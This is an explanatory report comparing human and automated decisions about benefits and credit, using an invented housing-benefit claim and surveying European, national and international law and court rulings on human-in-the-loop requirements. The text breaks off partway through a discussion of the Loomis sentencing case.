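# Human and machine decisions: whether they differ in kind, and whether the difference justifies requiring a human in the loop

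## What counts as a decision, and how people and machines make one

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Public authorities, lenders and employers use them to award benefits, grant credit and screen job applicants, and many legal systems either restrict the practice or require a person to take part. These laws rest on the assumption that a human decision differs from a machine's in some way that matters, even when the outcome is the same. Testing that assumption requires a fairly exact account of what a decision is and how people and machines each make one.

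The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines an "administrative act" as an individual measure or decision, taken in the exercise of public authority, that directly affects a person's rights, liberties or interests. Without the reference to public authority, the definition also works for a bank or an employer. A decision in this sense settles something for a particular person and takes effect. A statute does not qualify because it singles nobody out, and a score that sits unread in a database does not qualify because it has no effect.

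### One application and four deciders

A hypothetical benefit is due to applicants whose monthly income is under 1,500 and whose rented flat is their "main home". One applicant earns 1,300 a month and spends three nights a week at her flat and four at her sick mother's house. She clearly meets the income condition, but it is harder to say whether the flat is still her main home.

A caseworker would read the form, perhaps telephone the applicant, and weigh what she learned. The Upper Tribunal's *HK v South Hams District Council (HB)* (2017) shows what that weighing involves. In Britain, a tenant receives housing benefit for the dwelling "normally occupied" as a home, a phrase no statute defines. The claimant rented a flat in the English town of Totnes. In October 2013 she travelled to Slovakia for medical treatment and stayed with her mother, leaving her belongings in the flat and keeping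 her doctor and dentist in England. The council stopped the benefit in April 2015, partly because it now considered Slovakia her main home, and a First-tier Tribunal, the lower appeal body, sided with the council.

Judge Rowley of the Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside. The judge held that time spent in the property is highly relevant, but that a decision maker must also consider why the person is away, where she keeps her belongings, whether she intends to live there permanently, where she has registered to vote and to see a doctor, and what local ties she has. The lower tribunal had considered only the time. It had also applied the wrong test, habitual residence in the UK. The judge sent the case back for a fresh hearing and did not rule that the flat was her home.

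No factor on a list like that has a fixed weight, so two caseworkers could decide the invented application differently. One could grant it because the applicant's belongings are in the flat and her absence will end when her mother recovers. Another could refuse it because she sleeps elsewhere on most nights.

A caseworker also seldom decides alone. The Totnes case passed through a council, an investigating officer who interviewed the landlord, and two tribunals. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, rejects the common comparison between a model and a single human mind, arguing that bureaucracies make most high-stakes decisions, with written procedures, divided roles and opportunities for challenge. The fair comparison is therefore between an office that uses a machine and one that does not.

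A hand-coded program is the simplest machine that could replace the caseworker. A programmer turns the written policy into instructions. The income limit takes one line of code. "Main home" has no direct equivalent in code, so the programmer has to substitute something countable, such as sleeping at the flat at least four nights a week. The applicant sleeps there three nights, so the program refuses her. It would refuse everyone in her position every time, which is a gain in consistency. But the programmer has made policy by choosing the four-night rule. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* identifies this as a danger in any project that automates a vague text. The program also has no field for the mother's illness. The same chapter describes an automated assessment for state-funded care that had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because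 that person was an amputee.

A classifier, the third decider, is a learned model that sorts cases into categories: its behaviour comes from data instead of written instructions. A common type, logistic regression, turns a score z into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the office uses z = 2.0 − 0.5 × (nights away per week), with both numbers invented for the example, and grants the benefit when p is at least 0.6. Four nights away give z = 0 and p = 0.50, so the office refuses. Two nights give z = 1 and p = 0.73, and three nights give p = 0.62, so the office grants the benefit in both cases. The boundary falls between three and four nights, where the programmer put it, so on this point the two machines give the same result for every possible applicant, although nobody wrote down the classifier's boundary.

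In a real system, the 2.0 and the 0.5 would come from fitting the model to past decisions. The developer collects old files and records, for each, the nights away and whether an official granted the benefit. She starts with arbitrary values for the two numbers, computes p for every file, and adds up a penalty: −ln(p) if the official granted the benefit and −ln(1 − p) if the official refused it. With 2.0 and 0.5, a file with two nights away adds 0.31 to the penalty if the official granted the benefit and 1.31 if the official refused it. A computer then adjusts the two numbers to minimise the total penalty, which moves the model's probabilities towards what officials usually did.

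The applicant's 0.50 is therefore an estimate of how often officials granted the benefit to people who were away four nights a week, not a measure of how strong her own claim is. If the officials looked into reasons for absence but the data record only nights, the model treats people who nurse a parent the same as people who have quietly moved in with a partner. Someone in the office chose the threshold of 0.6; it did not come from fitting the model. With a threshold of 0.5, she would get the benefit.

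A model that used more than one number might match officials' decisions by applying criteria that no official would defend. The textbook chapter gives the example of an essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. It agrees with teachers fairly often, because good writers tend to use such words, but it doesn't check logic or facts. An office can also fit the model to an outcome instead of past decisions, such as whether a later inspection found that the tenant had moved out. The choice of outcome then determines most of the policy.

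The last decider is a language model, a learned model trained to continue text. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next fragment of a passage, using a very large body of writing. In instruction training, they adjust it with examples of requests and good responses, and with ratings of its answers, so that it carries out a request instead of continuing the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier improvements in general-purpose models came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent ones have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used.

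The classifier's numbers summarise this office's files on this one question and do not contain the rule. The language model may never have been trained on any of the office's files, but it receives the rule as text, along with the application, each time it is used. It can therefore take account of a letter about the mother's illness that no designer foresaw, so the complaint about missing fields applies much less to it. Somebody still has to put the letter in the file, unless the office also gives the model a way to request information. The model might write that the flat remains her main home because she is away only to give care, and grant the benefit, but it could also write an equally fluent refusal.

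*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises concerns about that fluency, using benefit eligibility as its test case. A language model can produce a plausible assessment of a file, but it cannot guarantee that its reasoning matches the statutory criteria, that it would treat similar files alike, or that the applicant can contest the result condition by condition. The paper proposes a network of explicit conditions, four in its small example, that feed into the eligibility outcome and that officials can inspect and update when the statute changes. Its description of the model's limits seems right, but it is less clear that these limits set the model apart from people, since the lower tribunal in the Totnes case did not match its reasoning to the statutory criteria either.

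### Rules, standards and discretion

One condition of the invented benefit is a rule and the other is a standard. The income limit is a rule, which anyone with the payslips can check with little evaluation. "Main home" is a standard, which calls for evaluation in each case. In a dispute over care-home fees, Mr Justice Supperstone read "home" as "only or main home" and called the test both qualitative and quantitative, as quoted in a later ruling on BAILII, the case-law database. On that reading, counting the nights a claimant spends at an address is not enough to decide whether it is their main home.

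Statutes freely mix rules and standards. Under the regulations that governed the Totnes case, a tenant who was temporarily away kept the benefit for up to 13 weeks, or 52 if she was having medical treatment. These time limits are rules, but they applied only to a home she "normally occupied", which is a standard. The 52-week provision also included a standard, because the expected absence could be somewhat longer in "exceptional circumstances".

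The Council of Europe defines discretion as latitude to choose, from several legally admissible decisions, the one the authority finds most appropriate. Suppose the benefit statute also said the office "may" pay for three extra months where a refusal would cause hardship. The office could then lawfully pay or refuse. A standard, at least officially, does not leave that freedom, because the flat either is the main home or is not. A caseworker who gets it wrong has made an error that a tribunal can correct. Judge Rowley exercised discretion in the same ruling by deciding the appeal without an oral hearing, although the claimant had asked for one.

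The distinction matters in practice for machines. A rule can be written into code more or less intact, but both of the simpler machines replace a standard with something else, the program with a rule of its own and the classifier with an average of past practice. When a decision is discretionary, there may be no correct answer for a model to approximate. The Council of Europe asks authorities to apply their guidelines consistently while taking account of the circumstances of each case. Code that always pays, or never does, is consistent but ignores those circumstances.

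### Human in the loop and human oversight

A law can require human involvement in two different ways. Human in the loop means that a person must make, approve or be able to change each decision before it takes effect. Human oversight is the wider duty to have people monitor a system and step in when needed, without deciding every case.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from an overseer by her causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution; they compare her to a gate. An overseer is more like a switch, since decisions go out by default and she can stop or alter them. A caseworker at a benefit office is in the loop if no refusal letter leaves until she signs it, and an overseer if the letters go out at five o'clock unless she intervenes. An older scale of automation levels places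 these arrangements next to each other, with approval at level 5 and a limited time to veto at level 6, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them. Their definition of "in the loop" is stricter than the one above, which also covers someone who merely has the chance to change each decision in time.

Requiring a person to approve a decision guarantees little. A caseworker who signs every letter without reading it is fully in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux therefore think that a well-run system of oversight, which they find in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, seems to require.

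Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify systems by how the person can affect the result. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source, in this case the human, and continues with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the power to halt everything does not count. They call the human's role trivial monitoring if there are no real questions, an endpoint action if there is one and its answer is the final output, and involved interaction if there is more than one.

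In the benefit office, a caseworker who can only release or withhold the system's finished refusal is doing trivial monitoring. If the system lets her choose between a grant, a refusal and a home visit, she performs an endpoint action. In involved interaction, the system would ask her how long the mother's illness is likely to last, revise its draft, and then ask another question.

The two papers disagree about whether a caseworker is in the loop when the office requires her signature but she can only release or withhold the decision. Baum and Laux say she is, because nothing happens without her. Chiodo and colleagues place her outside it, with the supervisors, because the content of the decision is the same whoever has her job. The disagreement is partly verbal, but a legislature that wants human judgment in the decision, and not just a human delay before it, has reason to prefer Chiodo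 and colleagues' test. They favour involved interaction for its safety and reliability, but concede that the process becomes harder to predict or explain the more often a person's answers can redirect it.

### Differences in kind

The phrase "difference in kind" has a history outside law. In *Intellect*, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) returns to a distinction from his 1967 book on humans and other animals. He says that two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, and in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. A difference in kind is superficial if an underlying difference in degree explains it, and radical if none does. Ice, water and steam differ superficially, because they behave in wholly different ways but consist of the same molecules in different states of motion.

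Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, written at the RAND Corporation about Adler's 1967 book, argued that differences in kind are everywhere and prove nothing unless one restricts which properties count. A man with two whole arms differs in kind from a man with one, and every physical object differs radically from every other, if only in its position in space and time. She also noted that Adler would let an experiment count against his argument for an immaterial power of thought in humans. He would have to re-examine it if a machine could converse as plausibly as a person.

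A narrower definition is more useful for laws about automated decisions. Here, a difference in kind is one that would remain however well the machine performed. A higher error rate is only a difference in degree, because engineers may reduce it. The caseworker also has a mother of her own who may one day fall ill, and that is a difference in kind, since no gain in accuracy would give the classifier a mother. A difference in degree can still justify requiring a human in the loop for as long as the machine is worse. But unlike a law based on a difference in kind, a law based on a difference in degree has to be reviewed whenever the machines improve.

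### Four questions for any claimed difference

A difference between human and machine decisions can be real and still have no bearing on who should decide a benefit claim, as Economos's one-armed man shows. This report orders the evidence using four questions of its own, which lead from a claimed difference to a human-in-the-loop requirement. They are not a legal test.

1. Does the difference exist?
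2. Does it divide humans from machines, or only good deciders from bad ones?
3. Does it matter to the people affected or to the public?
4. Does the person placed in the loop supply what the machine lacks?

One proposed difference is that a caseworker considers why the applicant is away and a machine does not. This is true of the hand-coded program and the one-number classifier. It seems false of a language model that has the letter about the mother in its input, although separate evidence is needed to show whether the letter affected the result or only the wording of the reasons. Humans can also ignore the reason for an absence, as the lower tribunal did in the Totnes case. If the difference that matters is between careful and careless deciders, the natural remedy is a standard of care for all of them, and a compulsory human could also be careless.

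Suppose instead that the claimed difference is the caseworker's own exposure to illness and family duties. No machine has that, so the claim easily passes the first two questions, but the difference must also matter to someone. The applicant may want a decision from a person who could find herself in the same position, or she may only want a correct and prompt answer. The public may also have an interest in who exercises power over its members. If nobody has a reason to care, the difference is real but unimportant, like the fact that caseworkers have blood types and programs don't.

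The last question is about the working arrangement more than the decider. A caseworker at her own desk can telephone the applicant, visit the flat, and change her mind. The same caseworker may do none of those things if she has a few minutes for each file and a screen that shows "0.50, refuse" and a button marked "approve", partly because people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias). The applicant would then get the classifier's answer, even though the caseworker's sympathy and judgment were as real as before.

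## What legislatures have written about human and automated decisions

The oldest law restricting automated decisions is the French data protection act of January 1978. Journalists had revealed a government plan, called SAFARI, to link all its records on each citizen through a single identifier, and the debate that followed led to a bill on computing and civil liberties. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal 2020) traces one article of that bill from its first draft to the present EU rule. Lawmakers kept the idea in successive statutes over forty years, but changed its wording and the reasons they gave for it.

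### Court rulings and human conduct in France

Under the French government's draft of August 1976, no judicial or administrative decision that appraised human conduct could be based solely on automated processing. Parliament then extended this rule to private bodies and made it stricter for courts. Under Article 2 as enacted, an administrative or private decision that appraises human conduct may not be based solely on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. For court decisions, the article omits the word "sole", so such a profile may not be a basis for the ruling at all. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), adopted on 17 November, already contained the stricter wording.

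The act therefore barred a French judge from relying on a computed profile of a defendant, even as one consideration among many. In the United States, by contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a computed risk score in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Under the French act, a benefit official could use a profile if she also relied on something else. The hand-coded program that counts an applicant's nights away would probably have fallen outside Article 2, because it compares one number with a limit and doesn't build a profile of the applicant.

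Jacques Thyraud, who reported on the bill for the Senate's law committee, gave the reasons. As Djeffal summarises them, the legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and saw a risk that decisions would lose their "humane character". They also warned of a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a computer would have to interpret the law. But they accepted that human decisions might be "fallible".

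The worry about losing humane character concerns a defect in the machine's decision, while the worry about a flight from responsibility concerns officials who hide behind the computer's answer. The legislators granted that people make mistakes, so they were not defending human decisions as more accurate. Article 3 of the act also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind an automated result. That right would be useful whether a person or a machine made the decision, and a machine could in principle satisfy it.

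### The EU directive of 1995

The European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990) proposed a data protection directive, a type of European law that member states must carry over into their own statutes. Article 14 of the proposal followed the French wording closely but dropped the special rule for courts. It would have given people a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct solely on the basis of an automatically produced profile.

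The Commission's reason for the article was new. It wanted to protect people's interest "in participating in the making of decisions" that are important to them. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the passage, which also warns that people can no longer influence an institution if it decides solely on their "data shadow". In the benefit office example, the shadow would be the entry "four nights away", and the applicant could not mention her mother.

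That is a fair complaint about the hand-coded program and the classifier, but it less clearly distinguishes machines from people. A caseworker who decides from the same form, without calling anyone, also judges the shadow. Conversely, an office could invite the applicant to write a letter and give it to a language model. She would then have taken part, at least in the sense that her words could change the outcome. The Commission was describing a bad procedure, which automation makes cheap to run but people can also follow.

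In 1992 the Commission rewrote the article and gave a new reason for it. The Commission said that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision maker may attach too much weight to it, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". It expected this to become a major problem, which Djeffal reads as an admission that it was not one yet. He also notes that a warning against "misuse" implies that legitimate uses exist.

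The 1992 draft applied under three conditions. The decision had to be adverse to the person, which excluded choosing whom to send a sales brochure. It had to rest solely on automatic processing. The processing also had to apply a standard profile to the person's data, which excluded a cash machine's refusal to pay a customer who had exceeded her limit. The Commission's main example of a forbidden decision was an employer rejecting a job-seeker purely on the results of a computerised psychological test. The Commission said data processing could assist the employer, but "human judgment must have its place".

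The rules for lending were less strict. A bank could approve a loan on an automated risk score alone. If the score was negative, the bank had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for instance by delaying its answer until staff had made what the Commission called a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The European Parliament had wanted to allow automated decisions when the person consented. The Commission refused to make consent sufficient because job-seekers and employers do not negotiate on equal terms.

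The rule fits this second reason badly. The Commission was worried about people trusting the machine too much, yet the article covered only decisions based on nothing but the machine's output. The Commission narrowed the gap somewhat by explaining that the rule also covers a user who strictly applies the system's result. Bygrave interprets the final text similarly, counting a decision as solely automated if no person actively exercises any real influence on the outcome, even if it formally bears somebody's name. On this reading, an office could not avoid the rule by having a caseworker sign whatever the system recommends. But the article does not cover a caseworker who considers the file and gives the score far more weight than it deserves, which is the mistake the Commission was worried about.

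Article 15 of the directive, as adopted in 1995, gave everyone a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects or significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Such a decision was allowed in connection with a contract if it granted the person's request or if there were suitable safeguards, such as arrangements that let the person put their point of view. A statute could also authorise one, again with safeguards. The article did not expressly require a human to hear that point of view. Bygrave adds that someone who successfully invoked the right could make the organisation review its criteria critically, but could not make it change them.

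He also asks whether a machine can make a "decision" at all, since the word ordinarily suggests a mental act. If it could not, Article 15 would have had nothing to regulate. He answers that the logical processes of software are similar enough to those of a mind for the purposes of the article. Alternatively, the person responsible for the programming is the decision maker, even though she never sees the individual case. Neither answer requires a view on whether machines think, and the directive didn't need one, because its drafters only had to identify outcomes produced by automated processing.

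The concern with dignity comes mainly from Bygrave. He reads into the Commission's remarks a fear that data images of people would usurp the authority of the physical self, causing alienation and threatening human dignity. He also suggests that the mere insult of being judged by a machine might count as a significant effect in some circumstances. In the passages he quotes, the Commission discusses participation and officials' responsibilities but does not mention dignity. His reading is plausible, but it is his own reconstruction of what the drafters meant.

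### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced the directive and applies directly in every member state. Article 22(1) grants a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that has legal effects or similarly significant ones. It drops the directive's requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects. The rule therefore now covers the four-night program as well as the classifier, because refusing a benefit has legal effects however simple the arithmetic is.

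Exceptions cover decisions necessary for a contract, decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Consent, which the Commission had thought too weak in 1992, became sufficient. Anyone who relies on the contract or consent exception must offer the person at least the right to "obtain human intervention", to express their point of view and to contest the decision. This is the first of the European texts to name a human as the safeguard. That human need not be involved until after the machine has decided, and then only if the applicant asks, so the arrangement is closer to an appeal than to a human in the loop.

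Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting "without any human intervention" as examples of automated decisions. The nearest thing it contains to a stated reason for the rule is that organisations should correct inaccurate data, reduce the risk of error and prevent discriminatory effects. The means it recommends include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, which would improve the automated system itself. Human intervention appears in a separate list of safeguards, which also includes an explanation of the decision, a safeguard that Article 22 omits. The recital does not explain what the human would contribute.

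The drafters also left it unclear whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that a person must invoke. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), joint advice from Europe's data protection authorities, treat it as a prohibition and require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. The EU's Court of Justice later applied the article to credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling.

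Djeffal proposes a third reading, in which the article imposes a duty to design the whole system, including its people and technology, to respect the rights and interests of those it affects. On his view, a human reviewer is one measure among several, and an office would have to assess how much the reviewer helps. This reading explains why recital 71 covers statistical procedures, explanations and human intervention better than a simple preference for human decisions would. But it departs somewhat from the wording of Article 22(1), because good design does not make an automated decision lawful if none of the exceptions applies.

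### Discretion in German and Finnish law

German and Finnish legislators allowed full automation only for certain types of decision. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Unlike discretion, a margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether a legal condition applies. For example, examiners have this leeway when they grade a candidate, and a court will not replace their mark with its own.

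This excludes fewer cases than it seems. German legal doctrine officially holds that most vague terms have one correct application, which courts can review in full. A standard such as "main home" would ordinarily give the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Section 35a would therefore allow an authority to automate it, even though applying it takes a lot of evaluation. Section 35a would not allow automation of the clause under which the office "may" pay for three extra months in cases of hardship, because "may" gives the office discretion.

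Germany does not apply even this restriction everywhere. Housing benefit falls under the Social Code, where section 31a of Book X permits a fully automated decision as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and does not mention discretion. Both codes also require an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automatic procedure would not have found. An applicant who writes about her sick mother is therefore entitled to have the office consider the letter, even if the program has no field for it.

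Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, permits automated decisions in matters where nothing calls for case-by-case consideration, and the authority must determine in advance which matters those are. This exclusion is the wider one because it plausibly covers vague terms and individual circumstances as well as open choices. A Finnish authority could therefore check the income limit automatically, but an official would have to judge what counts as a "main home". The act also lets the system complete the rest of a case and issue the decision once an official has assessed the parts that need individual consideration.

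Neither provision gives a reason for requiring a person in such matters. Legislators may have thought that machines could not weigh an individual case, which was reasonable for programs that apply fixed conditions. Or they may have thought that choosing between lawful outcomes is an exercise of public power, and that an official who can answer for the choice ought to make it. Technical progress matters a great deal to the first reason but hardly at all to the second, because a language model that weighed hardship as sensibly as an experienced caseworker would still not be a public official.

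The two countries' provisions also differ in whether better software could change how they apply. Finnish authorities have to decide which matters require individual consideration, and the answer arguably depends partly on what the available system can do. In Germany, discretion comes from the statute, so an authority has it wherever the statute uses the word "may", however capable the software is.

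### Oversight and judging in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates products as well as decisions. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

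Human overseers must also be able to remain aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The Commission had raised this concern in 1992, and it became part of the same article that requires human oversight. The article obliges the provider to make this awareness possible, but it can't ensure that an overseer with two hundred files acts on it. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

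Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight rather than a human in the loop, so it does not by itself require a person to decide every benefit claim. The Act would not cover the hand-coded program in the earlier example, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to that program.

Recital 61 makes a stronger statement about courts. It says AI tools can support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It cites possible bias, error and opacity as reasons to treat AI that helps courts interpret facts and law as high-risk. Those are reasons for caution about any fallible tool, but the recital does not explain why the final decision must stay human if the tool becomes reliable and transparent. No article of the Act bans automated judgments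 outright. The French law of 1978 was stricter in one respect, because it barred judges from relying on a personality profile even to support their own reasoning.

Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined the EU policy documents on AI that preceded the Act. She argues that they treat human oversight as a meaningful precaution without considering the research on its shortcomings, and so reproduce an unhelpful opposition between human and machine. Article 14 partly answers this criticism by acknowledging automation bias. Koulu also observes that legal writers often treat the human element as indispensable in itself and somehow connected with democratic legitimacy, but seldom explain the connection at any length. The same is true of much of this legislation, and Recital 61 is a fair example.

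### The rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Britain has moved furthest from the original European model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Ministers may specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

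British law's main prohibition on fully automated decisions now covers significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Organisations may fully automate most other significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law thus still provides for human involvement, but largely as a remedy. Organisations no longer have to fit an ordinary decision into one of the old exceptions to automate it.

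The European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction in November 2025. Its draft would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are lawful. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have taken the decision. The second change would matter most, because if an available caseworker makes automation unnecessary, human decisions are the default and the organisation has to justify automating them. Under the proposal, it could choose either. The 2016 wording applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt an amendment.

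EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. The duties will apply from December 2027 for uses such as benefit assessment, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. California's law of September 2026 addresses the narrower problem of employers firing people based on AI alone. This is close to the case that concerned the Commission in 1992, but the person affected already has a job.

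### The international spread of the right

According to Bygrave, fewer than a handful of countries had a provision of this kind before the 1995 directive. The early data protection laws of the German state of Hesse and of West Germany had none, and neither did the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international data protection treaty.

*From digital rights to international human rights* (Shany, December 2023) lists laws on several continents that include a right to a human decision. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people reject a decision made solely by automated means if it significantly affects their rights and interests. Several American states had added a version of the right to their consumer laws, and an African Union convention that includes it had entered into force in June 2023. Shany concludes that the right is well on its way to becoming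 a universal human right, but concedes that its content is still in flux, since some laws ban automated decisions while others let people opt out or appeal.

One of his examples fits the name poorly. The revised Convention 108, agreed in 2018, protects people from significant, solely automated decisions taken "without having his or her views taken into consideration". By that wording, an automated decision that took those views into account would be acceptable. The provision amounts to a right to be heard, which is almost the same as the participation interest of 1990. It is a right to a human decision only if we also assume that hearing someone requires a human.

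The number of countries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because legislatures copied a great deal from existing laws. If thirty of them had independently concluded that people should not be left to machines, that would suggest a widely shared conviction, though not necessarily a correct one. Djeffal compared countries that belong to Convention 108 but not to the EU. Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Monaco had provisions identical or very close to the 1995 directive. Liechtenstein and Mauritius had aligned theirs with Article 22. Morocco and Senegal followed the French act, including its stricter treatment of courts. Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no rule on the subject.

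Most of the texts descend from a single sentence that French legislators wrote in the 1970s. States had practical reasons to borrow it, since the directive bound every member of the EU. Some countries made changes. Uruguay requires organisations to disclose the valuation criteria they used, and Azerbaijan and Switzerland gave people a more general right to object than Article 22 does.

### Three assumptions behind the laws

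Legislators have relied on at least three assumptions, often in the same document, and each needs its own evidence. One is that machines cannot exercise discretion, which most naturally explains the German and Finnish provisions and the French worry about computers interpreting the law. As a claim about ability, it can be tested, and it might be true of a classifier but false of a language model. But if it means that only an accountable official has the authority to choose, no test of the model's performance could refute it.

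Another assumption is that people defer to machines. It underlies the French "flight from responsibility", the Commission's explanation of 1992 and the reference to automation bias in Article 14. This is a claim about human weakness and does not imply that the machine decides badly or differently from a person. Deferring to a machine that was always right would hardly make the results less accurate.

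It is also an awkward argument for requiring a human in the loop, because the person the law adds is the one likely to defer. If people cannot resist a score, the more direct remedies are to keep the score from them, as the French act did for judges, or to make them record their own view before they see it. Legislators who add a reviewer must assume that she will resist a score when others do not, and none of these texts shows how often reviewers do.

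The remaining assumption is that people are owed a human decision-maker. The right to human intervention in the GDPR and the UK act points to it, as does Bygrave's remark about the insult of being judged by a machine. On this view, even a flawless automated decision would fail to give the applicant something she is owed, so the claim does not depend on machines lacking skill or officials lacking resolve. That makes it the clearest candidate for a difference in kind, though the drafters did least to defend it. The consent exception is consistent with this assumption, since people can waive many things they are owed, but it suggests that the EU legislature in 2016 did not think a person must have a human decision even if she does not want one.

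One of these assumptions can be false while another is true, even in the same office. Suppose a language model weighed hardship better than any caseworker, and the caseworkers, knowing this, approved everything it recommended. The claim that machines cannot exercise discretion would be false. The claim that people defer to machines would be true, but the deference would do little harm. Neither fact would help settle whether the applicant was still owed a human decision-maker. Recital 71's concern with error and discrimination is different because it depends on how machines compare with people at a given time, and it weakens if machines become more accurate and fairer.

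None of these laws gives people the reverse right, not to be subject to a decision based solely on human judgment. This matters less in the public sector, where people can appeal to tribunals. The Totnes tenant could not refuse to have an official decide her claim, but she could appeal to a tribunal and then to a higher one, and both had to apply the law to her case. Bygrave expected Article 15 to matter more in the private sector because private organisations are not subject to the same rights of appeal. If a bank's software refuses a loan application under the contract exception, the applicant can require the bank to have a person look at it, but if a loan officer refuses the same application on a hunch, Article 22 gives the applicant no right to a review by another person or by a machine.

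## How courts decide whether a human made the decision

Laws that restrict automated decisions use words such as "solely" and "meaningful", so courts have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as hers. Some have asked whether anyone reached a conclusion at all, and others whether a person had her own reasons, influenced the result, or could have changed it.

These tests can lead courts to different conclusions about the same conduct. Suppose the benefit office's classifier recommends refusing the applicant who nurses her mother, and a caseworker opens the file and clicks "approve" on the recommendation twenty seconds later. One court could find that the caseworker made the decision, and another that she did not.

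### A mental process

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The official handling the request, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and then typed some details into a computer template. The template generated a letter, which he did not read before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it described as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later refused to waive most of the interest and claimed that the letter had not been a decision to do so.

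In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an overt act that makes it final. The letter was an overt act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

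Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and some statutes let a computer program's decision stand as the agency's own. Kerr would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without checking, missing a mistake in it. The official can't disown that letter by saying he meant something else.

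European legislators wanted human involvement to protect people from machines, but in *Pintarich* the requirement of human thought meant that the tax office was not bound by its own letter. The majority conceded that this might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted that, because human and automated work increasingly depend on each other. His doubt seems well founded for any office that uses software to write its letters.

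The majority's test could also leave people with nothing to challenge. If a machine refuses a benefit and no official has thought about the claim, then on a strict reading there has been no decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) says the majority required both elements for a valid decision. The judges were more cautious and called the test a general statement that might not apply to every issue, which leaves a later court free to review a fully automated refusal.

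### Reasons of one's own

The dispute over Eric Loomis's sentence was about the judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares an offender with a data group and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Nobody doubted that the judge had thought about the case. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

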